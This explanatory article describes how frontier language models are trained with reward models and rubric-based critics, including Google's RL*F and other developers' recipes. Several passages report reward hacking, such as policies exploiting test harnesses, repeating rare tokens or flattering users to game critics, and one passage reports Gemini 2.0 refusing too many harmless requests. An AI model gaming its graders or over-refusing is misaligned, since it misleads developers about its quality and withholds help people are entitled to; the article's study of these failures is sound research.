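# Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback in training frontier language models

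## The training loop and the two kinds of grader

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions and answer well. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can grade answers to an arithmetic problem, but not a letter, a summary or a piece of medical advice. For those, developers use two other kinds of grader. One is a reward model, which they train on records of which answers people preferred. The other is a critic, a language model that they prompt to grade answers, usually against written criteria. Google uses both and calls the combination "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", or RL*F.

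Training with human graders came first. A textbook chapter published by Manning traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI on learning a reward from people's comparisons. RLHF reached a wide public with ChatGPT in 2022. That same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model instead of human raters for some of the comparisons, an approach researchers now call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

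### One step of the loop

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about an overdue assignment. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The training program samples several replies to the prompt from those probabilities. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sixteen per prompt. A grader gives each reply a score, and the program changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then uses the changed model to sample replies to the next batch of prompts. The policy learns only from the scores at this stage, because the program doesn't provide correct answers.

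Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, puts the update in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is:

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. The advantage, A, measures how much better y did than an average reply to the same prompt. A positive advantage raises the probability of y and a negative one lowers it.

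Algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate that average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced and which Gunjal and colleagues use, takes it from the group of sampled replies itself:

A = (score of the reply − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Say four replies score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two don't contribute to the update.

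Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify an imperfect grader's errors. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give exactly the same advantages as the scores above, so a tiny and possibly random difference in grading changes the model as much as a clear one. Lambert mentions a proposal to drop the division, because dividing gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the sampled answers are right or nearly all are wrong. He adds that dropping it also has a drawback, since a hard question that only one or two samples get right may be exactly the kind the model should learn from. If all the replies get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For that reason, the first design rule in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) is that scores must vary whenever the answers differ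 in quality.

Over a whole run, the developer wants high scores from a policy that has not drifted too far from the model it started as, since that model already writes fluent and mostly sensible text. The usual objective has a term for each wish:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score over the prompts and the replies sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty. π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the policy's replies. A reply that training has made ten times more likely counts as ln 10, or about 2.3, in that average, and β sets how much each unit of KL lowers the objective.

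In Zeng and colleagues' exact solution for a known reward, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.5, scoring one point more than another reply multiplies a reply's odds over it by about 7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the grader's score almost entirely determines which reply the policy favours. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far a single batch can move a reply's probability but not how far it can drift over many batches. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved towards reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and that much of the code for such tasks turns them off.

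### The reward model: a score from human comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference data. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce this mark to a win or loss before training. In an example from Zeng and colleagues about an overdue assignment, one reply is a polite apology that promises a new date, and the other advises saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it. The label records only that the first reply beat the second. Lambert points out that the winner need not be a good answer. Both replies may be wrong, or both right, and the comparison still goes into the data.

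To get from such records to a score for a single reply, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that comes from the study of human choice and is much older than language models. It gives every reply a score r and predicts how often raters will prefer reply 1 to reply 2:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two replies score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose the first about 73% of the time. The other 27% allows for disagreement and mistakes. The formula follows from assuming that a rater perceives each reply's true score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the reply with the higher total.

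The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a number instead of text. Training adjusts its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P over all the recorded pairs, where P is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the reply that now scores 1.2, the loss on that pair is 0.31 and the parameters need to change only a little. If the rater chose the other reply, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order.

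Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%, so a score has no natural zero and doesn't show on its own whether an answer is good. The data also don't record why the rater chose one answer over the other. If raters tend to prefer long replies, or replies that agree with them, those replies will get higher fitted scores. Gunjal and colleagues list length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that reward models tend to overfit to.

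### The critic: a score from a rubric

A critic needs no preference data of its own. The developer gives a language model the prompt, the reply and grading instructions, then takes a score from its output. In the simplest version, the score is an overall mark from 1 to 10. Most of the recent research has focused on a version whose instructions contain a rubric, which is a list of written criteria with weights that are negative for faults.

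Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the critic's verdicts into a reward like this. For each criterion k, with weight wₖ, the critic returns gₖ = 1 if the criterion holds for the reply and 0 if it does not. Then:

R = [ Σ wₖ gₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |wₖ| (over all weights)

The reply's score is the total weight of the desirable properties it has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, with negative weights counted as positive. For example, a rubric for the student's email might have three criteria: it apologises for the delay (weight 5), names a new date (3), and blames the professor (−2). A reply that apologises, names no date and does not blame the professor scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

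*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out another common formula, which adds up the weights of all criteria that hold, including the negative weights of faults, divides the sum by the total of the positive weights, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The same email then gets 5/8, or 0.625. Under GRPO the choice of formula usually makes no difference, because for any one prompt the second score before clipping is the first one shifted and scaled, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes. Clipping does matter for the lowest scores. An empty email scores 0.2 by the first formula and 0 by the second, while an email that only blames the professor scores 0 by both, so the second formula gives the policy no reason to prefer the empty email.

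Both formulas are sums, so points gained on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. An email that names a date and blames nobody but never apologises still scores 0.5 under the first formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this as a weakness the policy can exploit by satisfying easier criteria to recover the points it loses on a hard and important one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the critic the whole rubric and asking for a single score. The developer then doesn't have to choose weights for the criteria, which is awkward, but nobody can inspect how the critic weighs them. When Gunjal and colleagues set the weights themselves, they used 1.0 for "essential" criteria, 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

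Language models often write the rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) divides the work according to cost. An expensive model can write each rubric once, ahead of time, while a cheaper critic grades every sampled reply at every step, which takes up most of the running time. With sixteen replies, ten criteria and one call per criterion for each reply, a single prompt needs 160 calls per step. Mahmoud and colleagues say that weak critics remain common partly because of cost.

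Human judgement enters a reward model through thousands of labels, and a critic through the wording of the criteria and the critic's own training. A developer can change what a critic rewards by editing a sentence, but changing what a reward model rewards requires new data or refitting. The scores are also on different scales. A rubric score lies between 0 and 1, while a Bradley–Terry score has no limits and no fixed zero, so a developer who wants to add the two must first decide how to weight them against each other.

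### Value networks and fixed checks

In reinforcement learning textbooks, a "critic" is a value network, an additional copy of the model that predicts, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward the reply will have earned by its end. Methods that use one are called actor–critic methods, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best known of these in language-model training. The program subtracts the prediction from the reward the reply earns to get the advantage. The value network predicts the grader's score but does not grade the reply. GRPO has no value network and uses the group's mean score as the baseline, so a GRPO run with a rubric grader has a critic in the sense of a grader but not in the textbook sense.

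Both graders also differ from a verifiable reward, which comes from a fixed check such as a unit test for code or a match with a known answer. Gunjal and colleagues show that a verifiable reward is a special case of their rubric formula, with a single criterion of weight 1 and a program in place of the critic. Unlike either grader, the program is not affected by persuasive wording, but it can still test the wrong thing or let a model pass without doing the task.

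### Proxy rewards and what goes wrong with them

All these scores are proxy rewards, numbers that training maximises in place of the quality that developers want. Quality can't be measured directly, so researchers check whether a gain is real with a reference reward, a more trusted score that they keep out of training. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, one critic supplies the proxy reward. The reference reward applies the same rubrics and formula to the joint verdicts of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Since only the verdicts differ, any gap between the two rewards comes from the training critic. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth. Their caution is justified because the panel grades by the same rubrics, so neither score penalises a fault that the rubrics leave out.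 To catch such faults, they also use judges who work without the rubrics.

Reference rewards for reward models work the same way. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert describes two designs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and ran reinforcement learning against only the smaller ones. Researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and used one model for training and the other for testing.

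Over-optimisation is training past the point where real quality stalls or falls while the proxy reward still rises. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score peaked and then declined. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old. The problem is what the proxy measures, so testing on held-out prompts will not reveal it if the same grader marks them.

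In reward hacking, a policy exploits a specific flaw in its grader to gain reward without doing the task better. Lambert's examples include repeating rare tokens that score well with a reward model, and exploiting the test harness (the program that runs the checks) instead of solving the task. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to whatever arises when training optimises an imperfect proxy, which includes every kind of over-optimisation. The narrower sense is more useful in practice, because a developer who finds a specific flaw can repair it. Over-optimisation can also occur without a specific flaw, as when raters slightly prefer longer answers and the policy's answers grow a little longer with every step.

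## What developers disclose about mixing human and critic feedback

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains RL*F in one paragraph. Google calls its reward model the "Data Reward Model" and its critic, which works from pre-defined rubrics, the "Critic". The Data Reward Model "amortizes" the preference data, meaning that people compare a limited set of answers once, and the model fitted to those comparisons then scores as many new answers as training needs.

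### How Google produces the two signals

Google takes some prompts from conversations between people and a model and others from conversations between models, and tries to cover all its safety policies and the main ways people use Gemini. To train the Data Reward Model, it generates several answers to each prompt, aiming for a representative sample of what the model would write. People then give feedback on the answers, often by comparing several for the same prompt. A representative sample matters because a reward model has little basis for scoring a kind of answer that nobody compared.

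The Critic grades answers without the labelling step. Google says critics have the advantage that they need no additional data and that its staff can revise the grading rubric offline. Google doesn't define "offline", but it probably means that someone can change a criterion, run the Critic again on stored answers and look at the new grades without a training run or new labelling. During reinforcement learning, both graders contribute to the reward, while a set of evaluations runs continuously to track safety and other measures.

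Google has not published the rubrics, only the policies behind them. These list six kinds of content that Gemini should not produce, including hate speech, harassment and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. To be helpful, Gemini should also fulfil requests wherever it can do so safely, and assume good intent when refusing. A rubric could turn the second aim into a criterion such as "declines without lecturing the user". Google doesn't say who writes the criteria. For the judges in its automated safety tests, policy experts supply some of the guidelines, and Gemini drafts others that people review.

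Google describes RL*F in the part of its report about safety and responsibility. In the general account of post-training, it instead mentions a focus on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". A critic that writes out a verdict counts as a model-based generative reward, so Google may well use critics for coding help and essays as well as for safety. But Google doesn't connect the two passages, so it's unclear whether the same mixture of human and critic feedback trains the whole model.

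Google had earlier used a language model as a grader in a more limited role. *Gemma* (2024), the report on its first family of open models, describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on human comparisons, as in Gemini at the time. Google also had a high-capacity model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models, and used its judgments to choose training settings and limit reward hacking. The policy never trained on those judgments, so they could serve as a rough reference reward. In RL*F, the Critic is part of the reward, so it can't serve as that reference.

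### What the reported results can show

Google uses automated tests to compare its newer models with the corresponding Gemini 1.5 models. An improvement is a decrease in violations or an increase in the scores for tone and helpfulness.

| Change from the matching Gemini 1.5 model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
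| Policy violations, text in other languages | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, answers about images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +1.5% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

Staff who reviewed the apparent safety losses by hand found that most were false positives or minor. The real losses mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, usually in creative writing.

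A second set of results comes from automated red teaming, in which Gemini models are prompted to search for inputs that make Gemini misbehave. Judges score each exchange, and the attacking models use the scores to improve their next attempts. Google found dangerous-content violations in 24.3% of cases for 2.5 Pro, against 43.5% for 1.5 Pro. Unhelpful answers fell from 8.9% to 6.1%. The drop in dangerous content looks far larger than the 0.9% in the table because attackers that keep looking for weak points find many that a fixed set of questions misses. For the same reason, 24.3% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users get dangerous answers.

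None of these figures isolates the effect of RL*F. Between Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Google changed the architecture, the pre-training data and the filtering. It also used more computation for reinforcement learning, revised the training algorithm and added "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Google credits the general gains to the combination of these changes, including 2.5 Pro's rise of 122 points on LMArena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

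Knowing that a model was trained with RL*F is also not enough to predict whether its helpfulness will rise or fall. Google lists the same safety methods, including RL*F, for both the 2.0 and 2.5 generations. Yet compared with the same 1.5 baseline, helpfulness fell by 13.2% in 2.0 Flash and rose by 13.6% in 2.5 Flash. Google explains that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests and that it concentrated on fixing this in 2.5. If the method was the same, the reversal must be due to what Google asked the graders to reward, or to some other change.

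The judges may also overlook the same faults as the Critic. In the red teaming, they are a mixture of prompted and fine-tuned Gemini models, and Google builds its automated evaluations from the same policies and aims that guide training. Google doesn't say which model serves as the Critic, but if it is also a Gemini model, training could make an answer look better to both the Critic and the judges without improving it. The LMArena votes avoid this problem because people cast them, but they measure general appeal rather than safety.

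Google's tables don't include a clean test of what the Data Reward Model and the Critic each contribute. Such a test would train three copies of one fine-tuned model with the same prompts and the same amount of computation: one on the Data Reward Model alone, one on the Critic alone and one on both. People, or graders not used in training, would then compare the results.

### What later Gemini documents add

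Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) still uses the term "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" but no longer explains it. The term appears only in a list of safety measures, between supervised fine-tuning and the safety policies. The card also lists human-preference data among the post-training data, so people's comparisons were still used in some form. Its safety table shows violations in text down by 10.4% from 2.5 Pro and violations in answers about images up by 3.1%. As before, these automated scores compare two whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of human and critic feedback.

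For risks and mitigations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the 3 Pro card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published that May, refers them to the 3.1 Pro card. Both lead back to the 3 Pro card's single line from November 2025, which readers need the Gemini 2.5 report to understand. The cards for two later models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), have no entry for mitigations and don't mention critic feedback. This is weak evidence that Google dropped the method, because both models descend from earlier Gemini 3 models and model cards often omit what developers have not changed. Google still uses human preferences elsewhere. Its *Gemma 4*, a public summary of that model's training content, lists them among the post-training data.

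Google DeepMind published far more about safety for Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, but little more about training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the documents, Zvi counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the accompanying safety report, and sums up the card's account of training as "typical method types". The training section of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) begins on page 8, and the next section begins on page 9. A page or so is enough to name a method, but too short to include the rubrics, a description of the raters and the weights used to combine human and critic feedback.

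Human feedback is as hard to inspect as critic feedback. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's CRFM research centre, which scores the company's answers to a questionnaire, gives Google no credit for disclosing where its human data comes from, what instructions it gives raters or how much data it uses. Google argued that such detail could help attackers infer or manipulate the training data. It cited guidelines on working conditions that include paying above the local living wage, but did not name rates or countries. Google disclosed more about synthetic data, confirming that earlier and current Gemini models generate some of the prompts for both reward-model training and reinforcement learning.

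An outsider who wanted to know what Gemini's training rewards would need to read both the rater instructions and the rubrics. If raters are instructed to mark down answers that refuse too readily, the Data Reward Model will learn to do the same, much as a Critic would from a written criterion.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic published a much fuller description of its method in December 2022. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had people judge which answers were more helpful and a language model judge which were less harmful. They started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, so it would help with almost anything.

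The first stage produces training examples. For example, when prompted for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the helpful model suggests an app. The program then gives the model its own answer and a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and prompts it to explain what is harmful about the answer. The model responds that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy. The program then prompts it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea. Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle to produce four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts. People wrote some 42,000 of the prompts, and a language model generated the rest. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

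The second stage produces preference data. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which is better under one of the principles. Bai and colleagues recorded the probability it gave each option, such as 70% and 30%, rather than only its choice. When they had the feedback model write out its reasoning first, its probabilities became extreme, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%.

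Bai and colleagues pooled about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness with about 183,000 machine comparisons on harmlessness, and fitted a single preference model that provided the reward for reinforcement learning. Because both kinds of feedback were comparisons, nobody had to decide how many points of harmlessness equal a point of helpfulness. The balance depended on how many comparisons of each kind were in the training data, and about 57% were made by machine.

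RL*F combines human and critic feedback later than Constitutional AI does. Google's Critic grades answers directly during reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic used its feedback model beforehand, to generate comparisons for training a preference model. If Anthropic's researchers had rewritten a principle, they would have had to generate new comparisons and refit the preference model, though without hiring anyone to make the comparisons. Because the preference model only approximated the feedback model's judgements, the policy could exploit errors in the approximation as well as errors in the judgements. Bai and colleagues did see over-optimisation in policies that they trained for too long, which scolded users or added stock phrases of reassurance to their answers. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage this helped.

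Anthropic has published less about the proportions of human and critic feedback since 2022. Its 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists human feedback and Constitutional AI among its training methods without saying how much of each it used. When Anthropic released a much longer constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers. Readers can therefore inspect Anthropic's principles more fully than Google's rubrics, but how those principles become a reward is less clear than it was in 2022.

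### Other ways of joining the signals

Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, describes the closest match to RL*F. In its 2025 report on GLM-4.5, annotators compare answers for instruction following, safety and factual accuracy, and Zhipu trains a reward model on their choices. A language model also grades answers to the same kind of general prompts, using separate rubrics for prompts with and without a correct answer. Zhipu then combines the two sources of feedback. There are only about 5,000 prompts, spread over 139 narrow categories. For GLM-5, in 2026, Zhipu described a mixture of fixed rules, reward models that output a number and generative reward models that write out a judgement. It reported that the models that output a number give steadier scores but are easier to exploit than the generative ones.

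Alibaba's Qwen team assigns graders by task, according to its 2025 report on Qwen3. Fixed rules score answers whose format or content a program can check. Where a reference answer exists, an older Qwen model acts as the critic and compares the new answer with it. A reward model trained on human preferences scores everything else. The critic and the reward model therefore need not grade the same answer, and when they don't, neither can offset the other's weaknesses.

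OpenAI has disclosed a rule for combining two scores, though only for safety training. Its 2025 work on "safe completions" trains a model to give as much safe help as it can instead of refusing outright. One grader scores helpfulness, another scores safety, and the reward is the product of the two. Because the scores are multiplied, a very low safety score keeps the reward low however helpful the answer is, and a perfectly safe answer that scores zero for helpfulness gets no reward. For example, an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets a reward of 0.18, while one that scores 0.5 for each gets 0.25. Averaging would rank the first answer higher, by 0.55 to 0.50.

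In deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method, a model with access to the safety policy graded answers during reinforcement learning, and the grading needed no human-labelled answers. OpenAI had also tried adding scores based on written rules to a reward trained on human feedback. It is unknown how much of the total training reward comes from any of these methods. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the choice of reward signals and their relative weightings shape the finished model, but it didn't publish the weightings.

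xAI appears to have borrowed from OpenAI. For its refusal policy, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about the policy, "similar in spirit" to the deliberative alignment paper. Reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests follows, to sharpen the boundary between what Grok answers and what it declines. In some domains xAI also uses techniques similar to those of a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, the lead author's name on the safe-completions work. It trains on a mixture of synthetic data and data from its products. The description leaves out what scores the answers during reinforcement learning. A separate model grades refusals in the evaluation, but that doesn't show that a model graded them in training.

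Moonshot AI went furthest towards letting a model grade itself. Its 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes how the model writes several answers to an open-ended prompt and a critic built from the same model compares them in pairs, using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics express general values such as clarity and relevance. Prescriptive rubrics block known ways of gaming the critic, such as opening an answer with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. Human annotators write the third kind for particular situations. Human preferences also shaped the critic earlier, when Moonshot trained it to judge using a mix of open and in-house preference data.

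Kimi K2 also trains on tasks with verifiable rewards, and Moonshot, unusually, uses the results to continually retrain the critic. It hopes that learning to recognise correct proofs will make the critic a better judge of essays. Moonshot concedes that its rubrics may favour confident, assertive answers even when the question is uncertain. In early 2026, it reported using several alternative rubrics for Kimi K2.5 instead of one, to make it harder for the policy to exploit any particular wording.

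For Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a critic, a large reasoning model from the Qwen family, to predict human preferences. The critic reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and scores each one. Comparing every pair of sixteen answers to a prompt would take 120 judgements, so Nvidia arranges the answers in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes sixteen. Because the preference data already shapes the critic's scores, there is no separate reward model to weigh against them.

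At DeepSeek, critic judgements have replaced much of the human labelling. The helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1 was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model choosing the better answer in each pair. The developers queried the earlier model four times per pair, shuffled the order of the answers to offset any bias toward the first, and kept only the pairs with a clear margin. They used this reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because they found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. At the end of 2025, the company described a generative reward model for DeepSeek-V3.2 that applies a separate rubric to each general prompt.

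The table gathers the recipes. Each describes the model or method named, and a developer may since have changed it.

| Developer and recipe | Human signal | Critic signal | How they join | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Comparisons of model answers | Prompted model with rubrics | Both feed the reward | Weights, rubrics, rater instructions |
| Anthropic, Constitutional AI | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmlessness, from principles | One preference model fitted to both | Proportions in current Claude models |
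| OpenAI, safe completions | Written safety policies | Graders for safety and helpfulness | Scores multiplied | Share of the full training reward |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 refusals | Written refusal policy | Not stated for training | Not stated | What supplies the reward |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Preference data for the critic; some rubrics | The model's own comparisons | Human data prepares the critic | Amount of preference data |
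| Zhipu, GLM-4.5 | Comparisons by annotators | Model with rubrics | Sources merged | The merging rule |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Preference data | Model with a reference answer | Different tasks use different graders | Balance between tasks |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Nano | Preference data | Reasoning model that scores pairs | Human data trains the critic | Little; Nvidia released the grader |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Little direct preference signal described | Comparisons by an earlier model | Fitted reward model, added to rule-based rewards | Who applied the safety labels |

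### Reasons that developers give, and reasons they leave out

Developers most often cite speed and the cost of labels as reasons to use critics, and both advantages that Google claims are of this kind. Bai and colleagues made the same point in 2022, writing that changing the objective no longer required collecting new labels. This is true, but critics have other expenses. Running a language model on every sampled answer takes computation, and a developer who edits a criterion still needs some evidence that the new grades are better. The most direct evidence comes from comparing them with human judgements.

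Developers also say they use critic feedback to make the training policy explicit. Bai and colleagues wanted to state the goals of training in a short list that anyone could read, because those goals are hard to see in tens of thousands of individual labels. OpenAI made a related argument for deliberative alignment, saying that a model should learn safety standards from their text rather than guess them from labelled examples. Anthropic published its principles, so people outside the company can read them too, whereas a private rubric makes the policy clearer only to the developer's own staff.

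Moonshot introduced its self-critique to extend training to tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Google claims more broadly that verifiable and generative rewards together provide "more sophisticated and scalable feedback signals". Google also describes coverage as a goal for collecting prompts, which come from both people and models, but it doesn't claim that the Critic judges a wider range of answers correctly.

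Only Zhipu states outright that merging human and model feedback makes the reward more reliable and reduces the limitations of each source. This is the most direct argument for mixing the two, rather than just for using critics. The claim is empirical, but the GLM-4.5 report doesn't compare the merged reward with a reward from each source alone.

The other reasons are inferences. Google explains what a critic adds but not why it keeps the Data Reward Model. One likely reason is that people notice qualities nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a patronising tone or a joke that falls flat. Another is that Google already had a large stock of comparisons to use. A critic would also have been convenient for correcting Gemini 2.0's excessive refusals, because a few new criteria can change how it grades a whole class of requests. Google reports that it corrected the refusals and that it works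 on both kinds of grader, but doesn't say which one produced the improvement.

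## What the mathematics says about combining two imperfect graders

Zhipu argues for merging human and model feedback on the grounds that each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Mathematically, whether and how much merging helps depends on the rule that combines the two scores into one reward, and on whether the two graders tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a policy writes three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt. The reward model scores them 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1, and the critic scores them 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. The reward model predicts that people would like A best, but A meets few of the rubric's criteria. C meets all of them, but the reward model ranks it last. B scores reasonably well with both graders.

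### Rules for joining two scores

The simplest way to combine two graders' scores is a weighted sum. *AutoRule* (2025) adds the fraction of rules a critic marks as satisfied to a reward model's raw score, then subtracts a KL penalty. With equal weights, A scores highest at 0.90, followed by B at 0.80 and C at 0.55. With a weight of 0.8 on the critic, C scores highest at 0.82, just ahead of B at 0.80, and A drops to 0.54. B scores highest only if the critic's weight is between about 0.58 and 0.78.

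In a weighted sum, a point from one grader is always worth the same number of points from the other. Adding a constant to every reward-model score doesn't change which answer wins, because all three gain equally, but stretching or shrinking the scores can. A reward model trained on noisier labels might rank the answers the same way with half the spread, at 0.75, 0.4 and 0.05. With equal weights, B would then have the highest total instead of A, even though neither grader's ranking had changed.

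A pass-or-fail gate uses one grader to exclude answers and the other to rank the rest. If the critic's score must be at least 0.5, the gate excludes A, and B beats C on the reward model's score. *CARE* (2026) builds a gate by multiplying a rubric score by a set of pass-or-fail verdicts, so a single failure reduces the reward to zero. This works because its rubric score is never negative. A reward model's score can be negative, and multiplying by zero would raise a failed answer's score from −1 to 0.

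Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *GDPO* a gate between two rewards, which lets the policy earn the second only if the first reaches a threshold. They recommend it when one reward is much easier to earn, because they found the policy often concentrates on the easy reward whatever the weights are. Using a gate means assuming that the threshold means the same thing on every prompt, and the gate treats all answers above it alike. If every answer to a prompt fails, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

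*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) avoids the last problem by giving failed and passed answers separate bands of scores. A program acts as the gate, deciding which band each maths answer falls in, and a reward model then ranks the answers within each band. If we apply the same formula to our three answers, with the critic as the gate and bands extending 0.1 either side of 0 and 1, A gets −0.1, B gets 1.1 and C gets 0.9. Tao and colleagues had good reason to use the program as the gate, because on a set of maths problems that are hard to check, their best checking program accepted no wrong answers, though it missed about a third of the right ones. The reward model, at its most lenient threshold, accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

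A constraint sets a minimum for the average of one score while training maximises the other. Suppose the critic's average must be at least 0.5. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the best policy gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its average critic score is 0.5, and its average reward-model score is 1.22, compared with 0.8 for always giving B. So a constraint permits an answer that a gate would block, as long as other answers keep the average high enough. That may be acceptable for tone, but not for dangerous instructions. A constraint is a weighted sum in which the developer chooses the minimum and training adjusts the weight to meet it. Here the weight on the critic settles at 0.58, where A and B have equal weighted sums. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) describes its method as constrained reinforcement learning but uses a gate, because it keeps rubric verdicts out of the reward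 and uses them to reject whole groups of answers before the update.

Routing sends each prompt to one grader. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) uses a fixed check where an answer is verifiable and a reward model where the question is open-ended. In our example, routing picks A if the prompt goes to the reward model and C if it goes to the critic. Routing never has to compare the two scales within a prompt, but the scales can still matter across prompts. The paper subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, so prompts whose grader spreads its scores more widely have more influence on the policy.

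### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule from a stated goal, which is that an answer should be good in every respect. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and r_ref is the reference answer's score. They use the logarithm of this probability as the reward, and for two graders they add the logarithms:

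u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

Adding the logs of two probabilities gives the log of their product, so if the two judgements of an answer are independent, u is the log of the probability that the answer is good in both respects. Without independence, the two probabilities don't determine the probability of both. An answer that is 80% likely to be helpful and 80% likely to be harmless has a 64% chance of being both if the judgements are independent, but otherwise the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

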